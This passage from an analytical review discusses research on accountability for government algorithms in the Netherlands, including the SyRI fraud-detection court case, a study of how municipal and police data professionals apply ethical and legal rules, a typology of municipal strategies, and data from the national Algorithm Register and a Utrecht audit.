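By then no municipality was using SyRI, since the last two projects had ended in 2019. The judgment mainly affected what the government could do next.

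### Three kinds of question

Wieringa noticed that the participants often wanted different things explained. They sort the questions into three kinds:

- *Decision-making* questions are about the choice to have the system. Why does the government want it, and which public values does it serve? The term does not refer to the decisions that the software makes.
- *Functionality* questions are about how the system works and how its makers built and tested it.
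- *Deployment* questions are about its use in a particular setting, such as a poor neighbourhood.

The coalition mainly asked about decision-making and deployment. It believed that SyRI changed the relationship between citizens and the State, because people might not know that the system had singled them out, or why. The State responded by discussing functionality, saying that SyRI was a simple instrument that supported existing work. Even if this was true, it did not address the coalition's concern, because a simple program can still treat everyone in a poor district as a suspect.

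The media took up the same two kinds of question as the coalition, partly because nobody could see how the software worked. The court concentrated on functionality and deployment. For example, it asked the State how it chose neighbourhoods. The coalition's lawyer, Anton Ekker, says in *Hi, I'm Anton Ekker and I won the first case* that the State gave no clear explanation. Regulators and, eventually, politicians asked all three kinds of question.

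The scheme helps show when people are arguing about different questions, but Wieringa does not apply it quite consistently. They count the Data Protection Authority's objections about proportionality and loosely defined purposes as decision-making questions. The court also found that the legislation fell short on proportionality and on limiting the purposes of data use, but Wieringa lists its concerns only under functionality and deployment. The court's proportionality ruling was at least partly about decision-making too, because weighing a system's benefits against its intrusion involves asking whether the government should have it.

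### The two gaps

The first gap Wieringa identifies is that parliament did not examine SyRI beforehand. People with less power or a narrower task later tried to make up for this. Wieringa concludes that accountability for such systems depends heavily on whether politicians are alert *ex ante*, before anyone uses them, and recommends that parliaments and councils pay more attention to all three kinds of question. This seems right but may not be enough, because better questions only help if somebody first decides that the bill deserves a debate. In 2013, members of parliament had two negative opinions from official advisers and did not act on them.

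The second gap is between what the campaigners wanted and what the court could give them. The campaigners wanted the country to decide what kind of algorithmic society it should be. The court reviewed only the legislation, not the system itself, and only under the right to private life. It said that attaching value to the competing interests was not its job. The coalition won, but the court left its democratic questions to the politicians, who had not asked them the first time.

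The title of Wieringa's 2019 opinion piece for Utrecht University shows that they held a similar view before the judgment. The second gap is thus partly a conclusion they brought to the case, though the judgment supports it. A privacy case can also leave subjects such as discrimination underexplored. *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI* (2022), a *Human Rights Law Review* article about SyRI, expresses doubt that existing legal frameworks are well suited to the discriminatory effects of algorithms.

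Later events also suggest that the gap was real. After the judgment, the government wrote in a letter to parliament, published on its Officiële bekendmakingen site, that risk-based supervision should continue and that only SyRI in its current form fell short. The ministry wanted to learn from the case and build a new system. By May 2020 the campaigners were writing to the cabinet about another data-sharing bill. The SyRI-coalitie (2020) asked the cabinet to put each data-sharing partnership into a separate bill so that parliament would go through the legislative process carefully this time.

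### Whether one forum can make up for another

Wieringa nevertheless sees the number of forums as an advantage. Regulators had expertise but little power, the coalition was determined but had no formal authority, and the court had authority but a narrow remit. Each prompted or supported others, and together they stopped a system that parliament had allowed. Some scholars worry more about such arrangements. In 2005 Koppell coined the term "multiple accountabilities disorder" for organisations that face a growing number of potentially conflicting demands.

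SyRI is a weak test of that worry, because most forums made similar demands during the public phase. The institutional phase is a better test, because the government then faced a conflict between pressure to fight fraud and its advisers' objections about privacy. It mostly put fighting fraud first. The advisers got some changes, but the government did not answer their main objections. This suggests that when demands conflict, having many forums may do little for the weaker ones.

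The rescue was also slow and depended on favourable circumstances. More than six years passed between the Senate's vote and the judgment. Success required experienced organisations, lawyers, two famous writers and a treaty right that happened to fit. Residents of Bloemhof and Hillesluis could protest in 2019 partly because the coalition had already spent two years publicising SyRI. Some of the most damaging evidence came from the Eindhoven and Capelle project reports, which fall outside the five types. If the municipalities had not evaluated their projects candidly, the critics would have had a much weaker case that SyRI was useless as well as intrusive.

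One reconstructed case can show that a system may pass every formal check despite clear warnings, and how a campaign can overcome this, but not how often either happens. SyRI attracted study because it became a scandal and went to court, so it probably received more scrutiny than most systems. The case also cannot show that a debate in 2013 would have changed the outcome, since a majority keen to fight fraud might have heard the objections and voted for SyRI anyway. Its predecessor, Black Box, may be more typical. The Data Protection Authority reported in 2010 that Black Box had no legal basis, but the system stayed in use until 2014.

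## How data professionals and municipalities work with algorithms

Wieringa had to study SyRI largely from the outside but had much better access to municipalities. From 2018 they spent several years among people who work with data in Dutch local government, while Isabelle Fest, a friend and fellow PhD candidate at Utrecht, studied the national police. The two noticed similar patterns in their material and joined Ben Wagner to compare it. *Paper vs. practice* (Fest, Wieringa and Wagner, 2022) examines how the growing number of laws and ethical guidelines on data and algorithms affects the daily work of data professionals in both settings.

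### Twenty-five municipalities and the police

The study is about "data professionals", a term that covers both data scientists and the civil servants who write policy for them. Many of the people the researchers met did not fit a single job title. Those in municipalities included data scientists, privacy officers, policy advisers and specialists in data ethics, while most of those in the police had a technical background. The study gives no headcount, but it does list the material:

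| | Municipalities | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 25 | 1 |
| Period | November 2018 to June 2021 | September 2020 to April 2022 |
| Interviews | 3, of about 45 minutes | 21, of an hour |
| Sets of field notes | 94 | 3 |

The Netherlands had 352 municipalities at the time, so the study covered about 7 percent of them. Those studied ranged from places that had invested heavily in data to small ones that had barely started. Much of the municipal material came from meetings between municipalities, conversations with civil servants, and events where the researchers gave talks. To study the police, Fest and colleagues relied on interviews and about five hours of online meetings.

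They chose the police and municipalities because the two are so different. The police enforce the law and build most of their algorithmic systems themselves, while municipalities provide services such as welfare and care and tend to buy their systems. If both have the same problems, a lack of technical skill probably isn't the only cause.

The researchers sorted what they had seen under ten headings, which they developed by combining principles from the UK Cabinet Office, a literature review on data science ethics and the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI. The headings were mission, lawful basis, human rights and good governance, privacy and security, subjective models, clear communication, accountability and responsibility, harm, misuse, and accuracy. The researchers did not use them to grade anyone.

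### How rules reach the work floor

Every system makes some errors, so somebody has to decide how accurate it must be and which kinds of error are acceptable. In the 2020 review, Wieringa treated this as a choice that officials should be able to justify. Fest and colleagues found that in practice, data professionals had a lot of freedom to make this choice themselves and usually had no standard to refer to. One police employee said that data scientists "generally just kind of make up" such things. Staff in one municipality joked about the "Lisa standard", by which work was good enough if their supervisor, Lisa (a fictitious name), understood it and agreed.

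Lisa's approval provides some check, because the staff have to explain their choice to someone who can refuse. But she works for the same organisation, and neither the city council nor a resident whom the system wrongly flags would know that anyone had decided how many such mistakes to accept.

The people in the study mostly knew that rules existed and thought they were important, but had difficulty applying them. At a meeting about a new human rights assessment for algorithms, a municipal participant described a lawyer who says that the team must follow a principle, and a data scientist who replies, "so do I need to go left or right?" Given a principle such as "prevent harm", the data scientist still has to work out what counts as harm in the project, who might suffer it and which technical change would reduce it. Laws are more definite but seldom mention particular technologies, and one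 participant remarked that no law will ever specify that WiFi is allowed and Bluetooth is not.

Some municipalities deal with these grey areas by asking first what they want to do, then whether the law allows it, and then whether they can do it in practice. A police employee said his team instead experimented first and consulted prosecutors and lawyers only if the result looked useful. It is presumably harder for a lawyer to say no once the team has something that works.

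Most participants did not regularly use the frameworks and relied on their own training and judgement. One police developer assumed that anyone who asked him for a tool had already made sure it was legal. But Fest and colleagues found that managers, policy advisers and users often knew too little about algorithms to take much part in decisions. Checks could therefore be missed because each group assumed the other had done them.

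Organisations had tried to make the rules more practical by turning them into questionnaires and impact assessments, but these did not always help. One municipal data protection officer tried a questionnaire from the Association of Netherlands Municipalities for finding privacy risks, and was fed up after an hour with much of it still to do. The officer said, "it's great, but I won't use it".

Data professionals did make ethical judgements, though often informally. A small municipality asked its data team for a dashboard about one disadvantaged neighbourhood. The team built one for the whole municipality instead, because it feared that councillors would take the figures out of context and use them for political purposes. This avoided the focus on poor districts that critics attacked in SyRI, but it also meant that unelected staff decided what the council would see. Fest and colleagues concluded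 that such informal decisions leave room for real debate about rights but involve little accountability.

Municipal staff were aware of this problem. They complained of lacking tools to control algorithms and were making their own, including purchasing guidelines, methods for finding bias and public registers. They also wanted to involve residents, but an adviser on digital ethics admitted that people talked about this a lot without knowing how to do it.

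Even a good instrument is only useful if someone recognises that a system is an algorithm. People with less technical knowledge tended to reserve the word for complicated systems such as neural networks. One municipal data professional expected that colleagues who heard about research on algorithms would insist that their municipality did not use any. Simple administrative tools and scoring models can therefore be overlooked, but they can still be harmful, as was SyRI, which the State described as "a simple decision tree".

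### Better principles or firmer obligations

Fest and colleagues said that another ethical framework would not help. They recommended that public bodies build existing questions into everyday procedures, give staff time for them, and return to them throughout a project instead of trying to settle everything at the start. They also wanted more people in government to understand data. In their view, data professionals have "far too much autonomy and discretion" because few of their colleagues know enough to challenge them. They warned against leaving hard questions to lawyers and data protection officers. They also thought public debate influenced professionals more than new principles would.

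This advice is sensible, but the study's evidence on laws is more encouraging than its conclusion. Fest and colleagues wrote that even legal regulation has little direct effect on everyday practice. Yet they also found that both organisations took privacy and security seriously and had implemented them thoroughly, with specialist officers and formal approvals. Participants knew the privacy rules best, which the researchers linked to the recent arrival of the GDPR. People at every level were also reported to be motivated to follow legal rules because these were not optional. The gap may therefore come partly from rules being voluntary, not only from their being vague.

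In municipalities, privacy officers had become responsible for privacy, and data professionals were usually not directly involved. Appointing a specialist gets a rule followed, but it also lets everyone else stop thinking about it. The researchers would rather spread the knowledge more widely, but they cannot show that this works better because they did not compare organisations that had tried each approach.

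The three researchers also had trouble with their own ten headings. They understood the same heading differently, found that points overlapped, and rewrote the results several times. In the interview that accompanied the study, Fest and colleagues described this as a eureka moment, because their trouble with the framework seemed to prove their point. It does not prove it, because sorting years of mixed field notes into ten categories is a different task from assessing one project, and headings that overlap can still be a usable checklist.

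The researchers mostly watched and talked informally with municipal staff, while police staff mostly described their own work in interviews, so some of the differences between the two groups may come from differences in method. The police material on accountability was too limited to show a clear pattern. The finding that rules are hard to apply is better supported, because people with quite different jobs kept raising it in both places.

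In the interview, Fest advised data scientists not to take on all the responsibility. They have demanding managers and users who do not understand the technology, and she urged them to hold these people to account and push back when others shift responsibilities onto them. This fits Wieringa's earlier argument that several actors may each owe an explanation for the part they controlled.

### Four ways of enacting an algorithm

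Municipalities differed widely in how they worked with algorithms. A data manager in a small municipality pointed out that Amsterdam had an entire data science department, whereas "we have to do it on top of what we're already doing". Wieringa's 2025 chapter, *Municipalities Enacting Algorithms*, is about these differences. It appeared in *Public Governance and Emerging Technologies*, edited by Goossens, Keymolen and Stanojević.

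Enactment is the way an organisation puts an algorithm into practice. It can differ even when the software is the same, as with the two towns that score benefit claims. Wieringa argues that researchers who want to offer acceptable ways of using algorithms urgently need to know how organisations enact them. Otherwise, they may write advice that suits Amsterdam but that the small town's data manager has no time to follow.

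From four years of contact with municipalities, and the material scavenged along the way, Wieringa developed four archetypes:

- frontrunners
- fast fashionistas
- conscientious cat-observers
- slowpokes

One archetype's name seems to come from the Dutch expression "to look the cat out of the tree", which means to wait and see before acting. The archetypes differ in their goals and in how they enact algorithms. Wieringa sees benefits and drawbacks in each, so the list is not a ranking, and what a municipality should do depends heavily on its situation.

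Wieringa expresses one preference, for the conscientious cat-observer strategy in municipalities that are just starting to deal with algorithms. Wieringa considers it "potentially more compatible" with the responsible and accountable use that the public and politicians currently demand. The recommendation does not extend to cities that already run many systems. Current demands can also change, and meeting them does not necessarily lead to better decisions for residents.

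It is unclear how far the typology applies beyond the municipalities Wieringa studied. Years of contact with the field can uncover strategies that a questionnaire would miss, but cannot establish how common each one is. If Wieringa met municipalities for the chapter the same way as for the 2022 study, partly at meetings and events about data, those with little interest in data were probably the hardest to observe. A municipality may also fit more than one archetype, for instance if its welfare department is cautious and its traffic department readily buys new technology.

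If the four years of fieldwork began with Wieringa's PhD in 2018, they ended around the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Since then, employees have been able to use a powerful AI system without their municipality choosing any strategy. Two researchers could test the typology today by independently classifying a random sample of municipalities and seeing how often they agree. It would be even more useful to know whether a municipality's archetype predicts outcomes such as how well it can answer a resident's complaint.

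### The Algorithm Register and the Utrecht audit

More recent evidence covers two of the problems that municipal staff raised, public registers and the use of internal rules. It gives some idea of how both have developed since the fieldwork, but it does not measure Wieringa's influence.

When Fest and colleagues wrote their study, the Dutch House of Representatives had recently voted to make algorithm registers mandatory for government organisations. According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), 513 organisations had joined the national register by 5 June 2026 and it contained 1,450 descriptions of algorithms, up from 471 organisations and 1,034 descriptions eleven months earlier. Descriptions grew by 40 percent and organisations by only 9 percent, which suggests that much of the growth came from existing members publishing more.

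The entries were spread unevenly. Amsterdam had published 69, Utrecht 45, The Hague 43 and Rotterdam 28, while most other municipalities that had published any had fewer than ten. Dozens of municipalities had joined without publishing any, and dozens more had not joined.

These figures are a poor guide to which of Wieringa's archetypes a municipality fits. The small municipality of Asten had 13 entries, more than the city of Eindhoven, which had six. A low number can mean that a municipality uses few algorithms, that it has not yet described them, or that its staff do not think of their software as algorithms. Dialogic's *AI within municipalities* (2026), an interview with a researcher at the firm about its audit studies in places including Katwijk and IJsselstein, reports that municipalities often do more with algorithms than expected. In June 2026 Katwijk had joined the register but published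 nothing, and IJsselstein had not joined.

An entry can still be useful to a resident. The Algorithm Register's *Reintegration Work arrangement* describes a Utrecht system that helps determine which arrangement a person falls under in the Participation Act, the Dutch law on welfare and return to work. The city classes the algorithm as "impactful", states that it is in use and gives an email address. People whom SyRI flagged had no comparable entry. The entry also lists two assessments, one on data protection and another called "Uthiek", a play on Utrecht and the Dutch word for ethics. This shows residents that the city made the assessments, but not whether anyone acted on the results.

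Utrecht's audit office concluded in December 2025 that the city had a policy for responsible use of algorithms but had not done enough to ensure that staff carried it out, according to Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes*, a one-page summary of the office's report. Staff did not apply internal guidelines consistently, and mostly did not follow up or monitor the risks of algorithms. The city informed its council only in broad outline.

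The audit's finding is close to what Fest and colleagues described three years earlier, and it comes from one of the cities with the most entries in the register. Publishing a description of an algorithm evidently does not guarantee that anyone manages its risks. One audit cannot show that other cities have the same problem, but smaller municipalities with fewer staff are unlikely to find this work easier.

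The audit office recommended thorough training, as Fest and colleagues had. It also wanted more central control and less optional ethics assessments, which supports the view that good intentions are not enough without some compulsion. It asked the city to distinguish more clearly in its register between algorithms with a large impact and minor ones. It also called for clear indicators and firm agreements about what the council should be told. Until the council gets that information, it may not know which of Utrecht's algorithms to ask about, even though it has the power to ask.
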